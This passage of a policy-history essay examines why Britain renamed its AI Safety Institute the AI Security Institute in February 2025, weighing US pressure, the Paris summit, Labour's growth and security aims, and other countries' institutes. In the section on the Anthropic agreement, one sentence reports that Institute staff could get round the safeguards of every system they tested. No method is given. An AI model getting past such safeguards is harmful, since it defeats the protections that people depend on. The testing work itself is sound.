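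"Retain" was a careful choice, because ministers had never confirmed that the Institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was franker when asked about access to the most advanced systems. He said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

A British law might not have prevented the dispute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the Institute can't compel companies to share models unless Parliament legislates, and the bill that ministers put off was meant to make the voluntary agreements binding. But if the law had required a company to submit its model in London and the White House had asked the company to withhold it, the company would have had to refuse one of the two governments, and American companies have more to fear from their own. Still, a British law would have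 given Narayan something to bargain with, since a company that broke it could have lost the right to sell the model in Britain.

The dependence was therefore real, and the new name had not ended it. The White House cited security as its reason for keeping the models from the renamed institute. This does not make it more likely that dependence caused the renaming. American officials wanted to test American models first, and would have wanted to whether Kyle had changed the name for accuracy, out of deference or on a whim.

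The dispute gives some idea of what happens when Washington makes a demand. Reporters had the story within weeks and knew which office had made the request, and a British official confirmed it. Nearly two years after the renaming, nobody has reported a similar demand about the name. The comparison is rough, because a request to two famous companies is bigger news than a private request to an ally, but it makes an explicit American demand a less likely explanation for the new name than a British guess about what the Americans would like.

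The words British ministers used in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence dictated their vocabulary. In September, with access to the models in doubt, Burnham went to New York and called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI, which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme". Burnham then proposed his compact on "AI safety", only weeks after the White House had restored the Institute's access. By then the phrase had become less risky, because Trump had begun to ask more of developers himself and his new task force had said they must report security incidents. In February 2025, Trump had been in office for less than a month and was announcing new tariffs that week. If ministers gave way over a word then, it was probably because they could not yet tell what would provoke him.

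## The Paris summit: cause or occasion

Kyle spent the first two days of that week in Paris, at the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's closing declaration. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the refusal as the first sign of the change of strategy behind the Institute's new name. The summit may have caused the renaming, or it may only have given ministers a convenient week to announce a decision they had already made. The answer depends mostly on when they made it.

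### From "safety" to "action"

Britain hosted the first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and put "safety" in its title. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there, according to the Australian Government. Near the start of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirmed that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI "in a manner that is safe".

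At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would handle severe risks. Several did so just before the Paris summit, but the French company Mistral was among those that had not, according to *The AI Security era has begun* in the newsletter Transformer.

The French hosts replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. Before the summit opened, BusinessWorld's *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff* described it as less focused on the dangers of AI than the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. France announced €109 billion of AI investment there, and the EU pledged €200 billion. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, concluded that even the EU's leaders, who had written the strictest AI law, now put competition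 first.

Critics and supporters of the change agreed about its direction. RUSI, a British defence think tank, complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the summit had turned to "boosterism". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the rhetoric of AI safety but were disappointed by the summit as a whole.

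### What Britain refused to sign

The declaration was called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories listed six priorities:

- access to AI for poorer countries and people without it
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without excessive concentration in the market
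- good effects on work and jobs
- sustainability
- international coordination of AI governance

They also announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

The signatories of the Paris statement still included "safe" among the seven adjectives in their second priority, and in a late paragraph they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. But they did not mention national security, weapons or cyber-attacks. On governance, they mostly listed work already under way at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere, and asked the various bodies to avoid duplicating one another's work.

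Fifty-eight states signed the declaration, including China, India, Japan, Canada and the Vatican, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Participants came from more than 100 countries, so many governments did not sign, but reporters concentrated on the two that had explicitly refused.

On the afternoon of 11 February, Downing Street explained why the UK had not signed the Paris summit declaration. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a spokesman said that the declaration did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal sufficiently with "harder questions" about national security. Asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, he replied that it had always wanted "to ensure safety is baked into AI from the outset". Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

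Both criticisms describe the text fairly, but neither fully explains the refusal. Governments often sign declarations they consider vague or incomplete, and Britain said it agreed with much of this one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government objected to. In the same report, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal for its own reasons. It questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy, and it wanted to keep working closely with American partners.

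The American refusal was easier to explain. The administration disliked regulation, and Meyer reported that many observers thought the references to inclusion and digital divides guaranteed it would not sign. Britain did not publicly object to either subject.

Ministers gave the same account for months. Vallance repeated both reasons in a Lords answer on 26 February, according to Westminster Brief. On 7 March Feryal Clark added that Britain had worked hard to agree a text that balanced opportunity with security, but had failed to reach agreement on some parts (answer reproduced by Westminster Brief). She also pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Twycross (2025), another minister, used almost the same words as Vallance in a July letter to a Conservative peer.

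None of them said which sentences Britain had tried to change. In Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), a record of Lords questions on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked Vallance which words the government had wanted to remove, and he promised to send her the precise details. An amendment about weapons or cyber-attacks would show that ministers had gone to Paris to argue for national security, while objections to "inclusive" or "sustainable" would suggest that they shared the Americans' complaints or had adopted them.

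### Following Paris or answering it

On the day of the renaming, Kyle himself connected it to the summit. In the interview that Brooksl posted, he said that Britain had accepted all the other agreements in Paris, but that he was very concerned about national security and the most advanced AI, which "wasn't taken care of" in the main one. He then described the Institute's testing as something Britain was doing about the problem.

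People who reported on the renaming disagreed about how it was connected to the summit. Some thought Britain was giving up on safety, as the summit had. Birtwistle, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, said that after refusing to sign the declaration, the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety'" towards national security. The summit had made "safety" look dated, so ministers who wanted to seem up to date had reason to drop it.

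But Britain had refused to endorse most of what replaced safety on the agenda in Paris. The summit declaration called for inclusive and ethical AI and mentioned human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. Kyle removed bias from the Institute's remit and gave it a team to work on crime. If he was following the summit, he did so only by dropping the word "safety" and talking about growth, and he was already talking about growth in January.

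The opposite interpretation is that Britain wanted more about danger in the declaration than the French would include, and renamed the Institute to provide the missing emphasis. The Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", since the British seemed to find the text too weak and the Americans disliked regulation. Transformer also denied that Britain was turning away from catastrophic risks, and called the renaming a "refocus" on them. It quoted Hogarth as saying that the Institute still took seriously the problem of controlling very advanced systems.

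The order of the public statements favours this interpretation a little. Downing Street complained about the lack of national security in the declaration on 11 February, before anyone had reported the institute's new name, so ministers did not invent the complaint afterwards to justify the name. They may still have prepared the two together. If Kyle had already chosen the name when Britain refused to sign, the people explaining the refusal could have known that an announcement about security was due on Friday and chosen their words to fit.

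Kyle did not mention the Paris summit in his Munich speech, his letter to Onwurah or the written statement to Parliament, which counts against the view that the summit caused the name change. A speech to foreign ministers was an obvious place to present the new name as a reply to the summit's declaration. He may have been avoiding offence to France, which other ministers were calling "a very close partner" on AI. Even so, his only known remark linking the summit to the new name came in an interview, apparently in answer to a question about Paris.

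Transformer treated neither interpretation as the main one and described the renaming chiefly as an attempt to please Trump. But it added that the argument for separating AI ethics from safety was older than Trump's return. It said the previous year had made clear that combining the two made it harder to act on catastrophic risks, because Republicans would reject a whole package if they disliked one part of it. Someone who believed this could have suggested a new name at any time in 2024.

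### From 10 to 14 February

Other governments had the declaration before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that on Friday 7 February EU officials sent member states a text "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to its title. Britain was no longer an EU member, but Vallance and Clark both said it had worked closely with the French team, so British officials had probably seen much the same wording.

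That weekend The Times published an interview with Kyle. According to Transformer's summary, he was confident that Trump would not oppose a law requiring the leading companies to submit their models for testing. Kyle was therefore still defending his AI bill in public less than a week before he renamed the Institute.

The summit opened on Monday 10 February. Kyle represented Britain because Starmer did not attend, as LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) noted.

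On Tuesday Vance spoke, and the signatories published the declaration. At 13:54 London time the Press Association reported, in LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025), that Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions. By 16:54 the agency had published the government's reasons for refusing to sign. Shortly after 19:30 Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, quoted the minister responsible for AI as saying only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". On Wednesday morning ministers were still denying that they had sided with Washington.

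The new name became public on Thursday 13 February, when Axios reported it, citing unnamed sources. Axios later added a statement from Kyle. At 23:07 London time, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) also reported the name, citing a press release.

Meyer's article in Fortune is also dated 13 February, but it is timestamped 7:01 pm in New York, which was 00:01 on Friday in London. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) and McKeon's report carry the same time. The department had evidently told journalists to hold the story until then. Fortune's report is therefore not further evidence of a leak, and Axios was the only one of these outlets that relied on sources.

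On Friday Kyle gave his interview and his speech. Politico, quoted by Transformer, noticed that the Institute had also edited its website, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models and removing references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare".

### When ministers decided

Kyle gave no date for the decision in his speech, letter or written statement. He had settled on the name by Thursday, when his department was briefing journalists about it, but the earliest possible date is much harder to establish.

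The announcement included new arrangements with the Home Office, the defence laboratory and Anthropic. Officials could hardly have settled these after the summit, so Kyle had probably been preparing the announcement for some time.

A weakness of this evidence is that ministers could have planned the package under the old name and changed one word at the end. The UK government's press release helps a little, because it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referring to the "UK AI Security Institute". Anthropic must have learned the new name before the announcement, but someone at the company could have approved a one-word change in an afternoon. The website edits suggest that staff had some notice, though it need not have been long.

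The Munich Security Conference is better evidence. It takes place every February, so its organisers and Kyle's office would normally have arranged his appearance well before the Paris summit ended. A speech there was going to be about security whatever happened in Paris, but he could have discussed the Institute's work on weapons and cyber-attacks without renaming it.

Kyle had also made some of his argument before the summit. In a statement on 3 February about protecting AI systems from attack, Kyle (2025) wrote in *The Government response to the Call for Views* that the country needed to trust AI in order to benefit from it. He told the Munich audience much the same thing eleven days later.

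In a letter written after 13 January, UK officials still described Britain as a leader in "AI governance and safety". Like Vallance's use of the old name on 11 February, this is almost no evidence of when Kyle decided to change the name.

Dated drafts of the press release would settle whether Kyle chose the name before he went to Paris. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government can withhold policy advice if it judges that the public interest favours keeping it private. Until the drafts are released, the most reasonable estimate is that he had already chosen the name or was close to choosing it.

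### What the summit can explain

How much of the renaming the summit could explain depends on whether that estimate is right.

| Feature of the renaming | If Kyle decided before the summit | If he decided between 11 and 13 February |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Partly. He may have waited until the summit was over, but Munich had its own date | Yes |
| The venue | No. Munich suited the subject | Partly. It was the next large international meeting |
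| The word "security" | Only through what he knew of the French plans | Yes, as a reply to the declaration |
| Ruling out bias and freedom of speech | Not through anything said there | Possibly, after hearing Vance |
| The criminal misuse team and the Anthropic agreement | No | No, there was too little time |
| How the press interpreted the name | Yes | Yes |

Paris could still have been a cause even if the decision was made early. France had announced the summit's theme long before February, and if Britain had seen the draft by 7 February, ministers knew before they arrived that the draft barely touched on danger. Kyle could have chosen the new name in January out of frustration with the French agenda. But then we would expect him or another official to have mentioned that frustration in the documents of 14 and 24 February. Those documents refer to the summit only once, when the press release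 places the speech "just days after" it.

If Britain had signed the declaration on Tuesday, Kyle would still have had a speech to give in Munich on Friday, with a new team and an agreement with Anthropic to announce, and he would probably still have had the new name. The coverage would have been different, even if the speech had been the same. Meyer relied partly on the joint refusal when he wrote that Britain was falling into step with Trump, and Infosecurity Magazine and Birtwistle both explained the name by referring back to it. They would have needed another reason to connect the new name with Paris.

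## Growth priorities inside the same Labour government

The ministers who took office in July 2024 had promised faster economic growth above all, and over the following months they came to see AI as one of the main ways to achieve it. On this account, the same government changed its mind about what the Institute was for, and Kyle would have renamed it whatever anyone said in Paris or Washington.

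### From the manifesto to the Action Plan

Kyle had sounded more worried in opposition. During the Bletchley summit in November 2023, as Labour's shadow science secretary, he promised urgent regulation of companies whose models could "spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons", according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023). Fifteen months later in Munich, he still talked about weapons but no longer mentioned misinformation or elections, though he did refer to a general duty to defend "our democratic way of life".

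But Labour had already made growth its first mission in its 2024 manifesto. In the chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, the party promised to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to data centres. One paragraph of that chapter contains both the pledge of binding rules for the most powerful models and a plan for a new office to speed up regulators' approvals.

Once in government, ministers moved faster on growth than on the rules. Within days of the election they asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had led Sunak's preparations for Bletchley, to write a plan for AI. They opened the Regulatory Innovation Office in October, and in January 2025 they replaced the chair of the competition regulator, whose proposals for promoting growth had seemed too weak. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, suggests that AI was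 so attractive because it offered better public services without much more money. Labour had promised not to raise taxes on working people, its own fiscal rules and rising interest costs limited borrowing, and earlier governments had already made most of the easy savings.

On 5 December 2024 the UK government published *Plan for Change*, which sets out its targets for the rest of its term and has five missions, with growth first and safer streets among the others. In a statement to Parliament the same day, also titled *Plan for Change*, Starmer (2024) said that the work began with "the strong foundations of economic stability, secure borders and national security".

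Clifford's plan, published by the UK government as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), followed on 13 January. Most of its 50 recommendations concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford listed the Institute among the country's economic strengths, alongside British start-ups and Google DeepMind's headquarters. In recommendation 23, he recommended that ministers "continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute" so that it could expand its research on model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience. He argued that the Institute's success brought Britain international influence, and that it needed continued investment to stay "attractive to top AI safety researchers". He also wanted a government headhunting team to learn from the Institute's success in hiring.

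The UK government agreed to recommendation 23 in a response published that day. DSIT would confirm the Institute's funding in the coming Spending Review, and ministers intended to make the Institute a statutory body. In his foreword, Starmer praised Britain's "world-leading infrastructure for AI safety".

A month before Munich, the government's main document on AI and growth gave the Institute a role under its old name. Clifford even treated "safety" as a help in recruiting. Neither he nor the ministers who answered him proposed a new name or suggested that the Institute drop any line of research.

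One phrase from Clifford's plan, "societal resilience", became prominent in February, when the Institute's staff used it in rewording the Institute's website. Clifford had used the term a week before Trump took office, so that part of the rewording, at least, did not come from Trump's executive orders.

### How testing is supposed to produce growth

Kyle argued in Munich that if the government understood and reduced the serious risks of AI, people and businesses would trust the technology and use it, and the economy would grow as a result. "The faster we can keep our nation safe," he said, "the faster our people can embrace the potential of AI". In the press release, the UK government promised that a "revitalised" Institute would raise public confidence, drive the uptake of AI and "put more money in people's pockets". Clifford had written that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy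 by 2030, a figure he took from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in Britain.

The first step is the weakest. A company considering AI to sort job applications wants to know whether the software works and whether it will get the company sued. It can't learn either from tests of a model's advice on nerve agents. Clifford addressed that kind of trust in a different recommendation, where he called for government-backed tools to check whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended". He also wanted ministers to build public trust with particular regard to "the interests of marginalised groups", which is closer to the Institute's early work on bias than to its work on weapons. The trust argument was therefore a reason for someone in government to keep measuring bias. Kyle could reply that his department was doing so elsewhere, which roughly matches how Clifford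 had divided up the work.

Ritchie and colleagues give a better reason to believe the first step. They compare AI with nuclear power, which permanently lost public trust in the United States after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and suggest that a large-scale disaster could be the biggest threat to a thriving AI industry. A firm with no interest in nerve agents would still suffer if an AI-assisted attack turned its customers against the technology. On this view the Institute is a form of insurance for the industry, though it is difficult to check whether it is worth the money because the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen.

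The comparison is awkward for the new name, though, because Three Mile Island was an accident. Equipment failed and the operators misread what was happening. No attacker was involved, so by the engineers' distinction it was a failure of safety.

Ministers also had to satisfy the companies that build AI. In Munich in February 2025, Kyle assured them that the Institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". This was true, since the Institute had no power to stop anyone from selling a model. But only a month earlier, ministers had repeated that they would make the Institute a statutory body and consult on a law for the most powerful models, so a company choosing where to open an office might well have wondered what powers the Institute would gain. The assurance would have suited any investor, but because the biggest AI investors were American, it does not help distinguish a growth strategy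 from deference to Washington.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which officials called the work of "the UK's new Sovereign AI unit". Clifford had proposed the unit in the last of his 50 recommendations to secure Britain a stake in frontier AI, for example by investing in companies, finding them sites for data centres and introducing them to the national security agencies. On 13 January ministers had promised further details of the unit by spring, and by mid-February they were already crediting it with the Anthropic agreement.

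The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Amodei signed on 13 February, is short and not legally binding. The two sides would explore how Anthropic's models could help people find government information and services, and they hoped to cooperate on science, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic would also share data on how people use its models at work.

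Under one clause of the agreement, the Institute's staff and Anthropic would continue to study the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems and reduce those risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". This repeats the trust argument in a document that a company signed. The word "safety" does not appear in the agreement.

It was an odd deal for a unit with "sovereign" in its name. Clifford had said that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own national champions. He allowed for partnerships with companies already at the frontier, but Anthropic is American, and the main project was to use its assistant, Claude, in British public services. In July the government signed a similar agreement with another American company, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant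 for GOV.UK, the government's website, initially for job seekers. Anthropic's agreement had accompanied the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security", but when the company announced the GOV.UK project, it still used the old word to promote its product, promising AI for government services that "puts safety first".

The deal suggests a motive for the narrower remit, though no document supports this explanation and the Institute's later conduct counts against it. DSIT was now testing a company's models while hoping to rebuild public services around them. An Institute confined to weapons and crime was less likely to embarrass a supplier than one that also published studies of stereotypes. But its staff went on reporting that they could get round the safeguards of every system they tested. A department trying to spare its suppliers would have found those reports at least as unwelcome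 as a study of biased career advice.

### Does growth explain the word "security"?

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, thought ministers had not gone nearly far enough towards growth. Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* argued that the government should have turned the body into an "AI Solutions Institute", a global centre for good practice in using AI. In Bhatti's view, France, China and the United States were concentrating on faster adoption while Britain had committed itself further to "narrow AI risk", and a new label, whether "safety" or "security", "achieves little".

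If growth had been the reason for the new name, we would expect one like Bhatti's. The Americans did roughly that in June, when they put "Innovation" into the title of their own institute. Kyle chose "Security", which has no obvious appeal to investors or start-ups. Ministers had also already given the work Bhatti had in mind to other teams. The Sovereign AI unit was making deals with companies and a new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT was following up Clifford's recommendations, so ministers did not need to convert the Institute as well.

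There is little sign that the word "safety" suggested delay to investors or put them off, though ministers may have dropped it for that reason. Ritchie and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said Britain had built a testing institute that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". They also report that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had urged Congress to keep the American institute when its name still included "Safety". Kara Frederick, a conservative policy specialist who went to work for Trump, told them that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". On that evidence, the people who objected to the word were American politicians and their allies, while the companies with money to invest were fairly relaxed about it.

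The people planning for growth also did not use "security" to mean what Kyle meant in Munich. Clifford wrote about the security of data centres and about economic security, by which he meant having enough computing power and some successful AI companies in Britain. When he discussed testing models, he wrote about safety. Either word would fit Kyle's reasoning, and officials could have headed the press release "Tackling AI safety risks to unleash growth" without changing the argument.

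Growth priorities better explain the exclusion of bias and freedom of speech. A government body that judges whether a model is biased will annoy either the company that made it or campaigners, depending on what it finds. Ministers who wanted AI in every hospital and council office had reason to stay out of such arguments. But they could have stayed out quietly. Clifford had not asked them to give up work on bias, and the pursuit of growth gave Kyle no obvious reason to bring up freedom of speech in front of diplomats.

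Ritchie and colleagues make much the same division. They argue that the growth mission would incline Labour towards light regulation, but they suggest that the renaming, which they think left the Institute's fundamental objectives unchanged, perhaps reflected a wish to match the language of American allies. Their only evidence for this is the timing, so it is an informed guess. Still, they take Labour's economic priorities seriously and looked elsewhere to explain the new name.

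### Crime, national security and what people expect

Within domestic politics, the word "security" more likely came from Labour's focus on national security and crime than from its growth plans. Starmer had made national security one of the foundations of the Plan for Change, and in his statement he cited a new border security command and higher defence spending as work already under way. Labour wanted voters to see it as tough on these issues. Protection from fraudsters, hackers and people who make images of child abuse is also popular with supporters of every party, while research on algorithmic bias is not. For these reasons, ministers could have wanted an "AI Security Institute" even if Trump had lost.

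The announcement shows some signs of this. The press release describes national security as "a key pillar" of the Plan for Change, and the crimes it lists frighten ordinary people. The phrase is weak evidence, though, because officials could attach the Plan for Change to almost anything. The same press release also calls economic growth a key pillar of the plan, and Starmer had said in January that AI would help with every one of his missions.

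Kyle claimed, without evidence, that the new name matched public expectations. In 2023, however, he had put misinformation and election interference ahead of terrorism when explaining to newspaper readers why frontier AI needed regulation, which suggests that people might expect more than the new name implied. His claim is plausible as a prediction about which subjects would be popular, but it is weaker evidence that voters cared what the Institute was called, since few of them had probably heard of it.

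The timing of the name change is hard to explain by domestic causes alone. Starmer had adopted his language about national security by 5 December, but DSIT's response to Clifford on 13 January still referred to the AI Safety Institute and its future as a statutory body. The new name became public on 13 February. The old name in the response, like Vallance's use of it in February, proves little about ministers' private plans. But a purely domestic explanation should include something that changed in Britain between 13 January and 13 February.

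Two government policies from early February could each have encouraged officials to put the Institute's work on crime and hacking first. One was the plan to outlaw AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse. The other was a set of measures on the cyber security of AI systems, which Kyle presented to Parliament on 3 February as part of the government's plan for growth. Neither seems big enough to have prompted a new name, and in the same four weeks Trump took office, rewrote American policy on AI and sent Vance to Paris.

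In Brooksl's recording of his interview on 14 February, Kyle described that week as a single programme. He said the government had been "very clear about taking the opportunities of AI" and about making it safe, and was now taking a "very focused look" at national security. He was still presenting safety as a government aim on the day he took the word out of the Institute's name, so he did not sound as if he had dropped it for growth.

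### A new mission under the same party

The British institute changed in 2025 under the same Labour government. That does not fit the usual explanation for a change in what a public agency does, which is that an election brought in a new party whose ministers had different aims. Nor was it the first time the explanation had failed to fit the British institute. It fits the American institute well, since Trump's commerce secretary had renamed it and rewritten its purpose less than five months after Trump succeeded Biden.

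The Institute began in spring 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Sunak's government gave it £100 million to build "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the use of AI, so its first purpose was fairly close to the one Bhatti wanted for it two years later. Then ChatGPT's success alarmed people. Scientists and company heads signed public warnings, and in May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June he turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Hogarth, who had written in favour of slowing the race to build more powerful systems. Kyle's change was much smaller than the one Ritchie and colleagues describe, in which a single Conservative prime minister took the body from promoting AI to examining its dangers within a few months.

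| When | Party in power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Conservative | Ministers set up a taskforce to build British AI and spread its use |
| June to November 2023 | Conservative | Ministers turned it towards safety and changed its name twice |
| 2024, before the election | Conservative | The Institute's published work on bias apparently stopped |
| July 2024 | Labour replaced the Conservatives | The name and the programme stayed as they were |
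| February 2025 | Labour | Kyle renamed the Institute, ruled out bias and added a team on crime |
| July 2026 | Labour, under a new prime minister | Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office and kept the name |

The party in power changed once in this period, and the Institute continued as before. This is only one body over three years, and an unusual one, because it had no statute and ministers could redirect it by announcement. The two parties also agreed about most of its work. Clifford worked for both governments, and in 2023 Kyle criticised Sunak for doing too little. An election gives ministers no reason to change an agency whose work both parties like, so the British record is compatible with the usual explanation if that explanation concerns disagreement between parties rather than elections themselves.

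A change of party could still explain the new name in another way. Labour had won the British election seven months before the renaming, but an American election had taken place since. If Kyle chose the word "security" with Washington in mind, the change of party that moved the Institute was the Republicans' return to power. But the events of 2023 are a reason not to rely on this explanation too much. Sunak redirected the same body more drastically that year, without a change of government in any country that mattered to it, because a new product had changed how he and his advisers saw the subject.

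## Whether other countries' institutes changed their names

Trump's return to power affected every government that had set up a body to test AI, and most of them, like Britain, relied on American models and trade. If his administration's example or displeasure made "safety" an awkward word in London, it should have done the same in Tokyo, Ottawa and Seoul. If Kyle had purely British reasons for renaming the Institute, other governments had no need to follow him.

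Only Britain's institute became an AI Security Institute, although Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that "a number of these institutes" had done so. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months after Britain's did, but did not replace it with "security".

### The names, country by country

Most of the founding dates below come from a presentation by the head of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami (村上, 2026, in *JAI-Trust*). She dates the American institute to February 2024, three months after the Biden administration announced it.

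| Government | Founded | Name | Change in remit since early 2025 | Reliance on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | February 2025, announced just before the British change | INESIA, unchanged | None evident | Has a developer of its own, Mistral, but the leading models are American |
| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute, unchanged | National security and competitiveness written into its mission | American models, large export market |
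| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, unchanged | New money for research on cyber defence | American models, and most of its exports go there |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute, unchanged | Work with American officials on weapons risks | American models, large export market, military ally |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute, unchanged | None evident | American models |
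| Australia | November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | New body | American models and a military ally, but it trades more with China |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute, no reported change | Little published | Large export market |
| European Union | May 2024 | AI Office, unchanged | Duties on general-purpose models under the AI Act applied from August 2025 | American and Chinese models |
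| United States | Announced November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025 | Standards and innovation, then tests of models before release | Does not apply |

Canada is the hardest case for the pressure account to explain. On 1 February 2025, two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich, Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff on most Canadian goods, then postponed it for a month. No other government in the table had more to lose by annoying him, yet Canada's institute kept "Safety" in its name. In September 2026, after Canada had pulled out of trade talks with the United States, Trump announced that he would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, declined to comment but told reporters that Canadians were "not enthusiastic at all about renaming things", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set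 up AI safety organization*.

His answer also shows why Canada is an imperfect comparison. Trump had threatened Canada so openly that its politicians could win votes by standing up to him, and giving way over a word would have hurt them more politically than it hurt Kyle. British ministers still hoped to avoid the worst of the tariffs by staying friendly. Heavy dependence on another country can make a government less willing to please it.

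Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore may have kept their institutes' names out of inertia, but Australia had no old name to keep. Its government founded an institute nine months after Kyle's speech and five months after the American renaming, and still chose "Safety". DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement between the British and Australian institutes in which cyber-attacks are the main example of a risk, so the Australians did not choose the word to mark out a different subject.

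The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, which a defender of the pressure account could attribute to its new name. But its size and experience explain that access at least as well. It had agreements with the companies before the renaming, and it was much bigger than most of its counterparts. Japan's Cabinet Office described the Japanese institute's budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American institutes.

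### One word for two ideas

Some of these names can't be compared with the British one, because many languages use a single word for "safety" and "security". French "sécurité", for example, covers both road safety and national security. The word appears in INESIA's full name, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) translates as the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security". "Evaluation and Safety" would have been just as faithful. Canada's institute also has an official French name, which uses "sécurité" for the English "Safety".

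So INESIA is neither an early example of the change to "security" nor an example of a government keeping "safety". The French announced it just before Kyle announced the UK institute's new name, but it could not have been his source for the word "security" unless someone in London had already decided to translate "sécurité" that way.

The German word "Sicherheit" also means both "safety" and "security". In 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an institute to examine how advanced models affect the country's cyber security. The Decoder's article on the decision uses "Safety" in its headline, *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, and "Security" in its first sentence.

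China can't be included in this comparison because the Chinese word "anquan" can mean both safety and security. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* lists China among the countries with a similar institute, but a Chinese translator would normally have used "anquan" in the British institute's name both before and after February 2025. Zhao wants scholars to use "anbao" for security, but would leave the titles of laws and standards as they are, and China's cyber security and data security laws both have "anquan" in their names.

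Japanese also has a word that covers both safety and security, but the government named its institute by writing the English words "AI Safety Institute" in Japanese script. Officials could therefore have swapped "safety" for "security" as easily as Kyle did, but they have kept the name. They do use both words. In December 2025 the prime minister told ministers to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and leave nothing undone on "AI security", again using the English word in Japanese script.

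Korean has separate words for safety and security. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), a guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, uses both to translate the title of the code's "safety and security" chapter. The institute's own name contains the word for safety, and the institute was still using that name in September 2026.

The fair comparisons are therefore with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, Australia and, as far as its institute is documented, India. Officials in each country had both "safety" and "security" available and kept "safety".

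### The Network drops the word

The only other body that dropped "safety" from its name belongs jointly to all these governments. On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, officials from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's stated aim was to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

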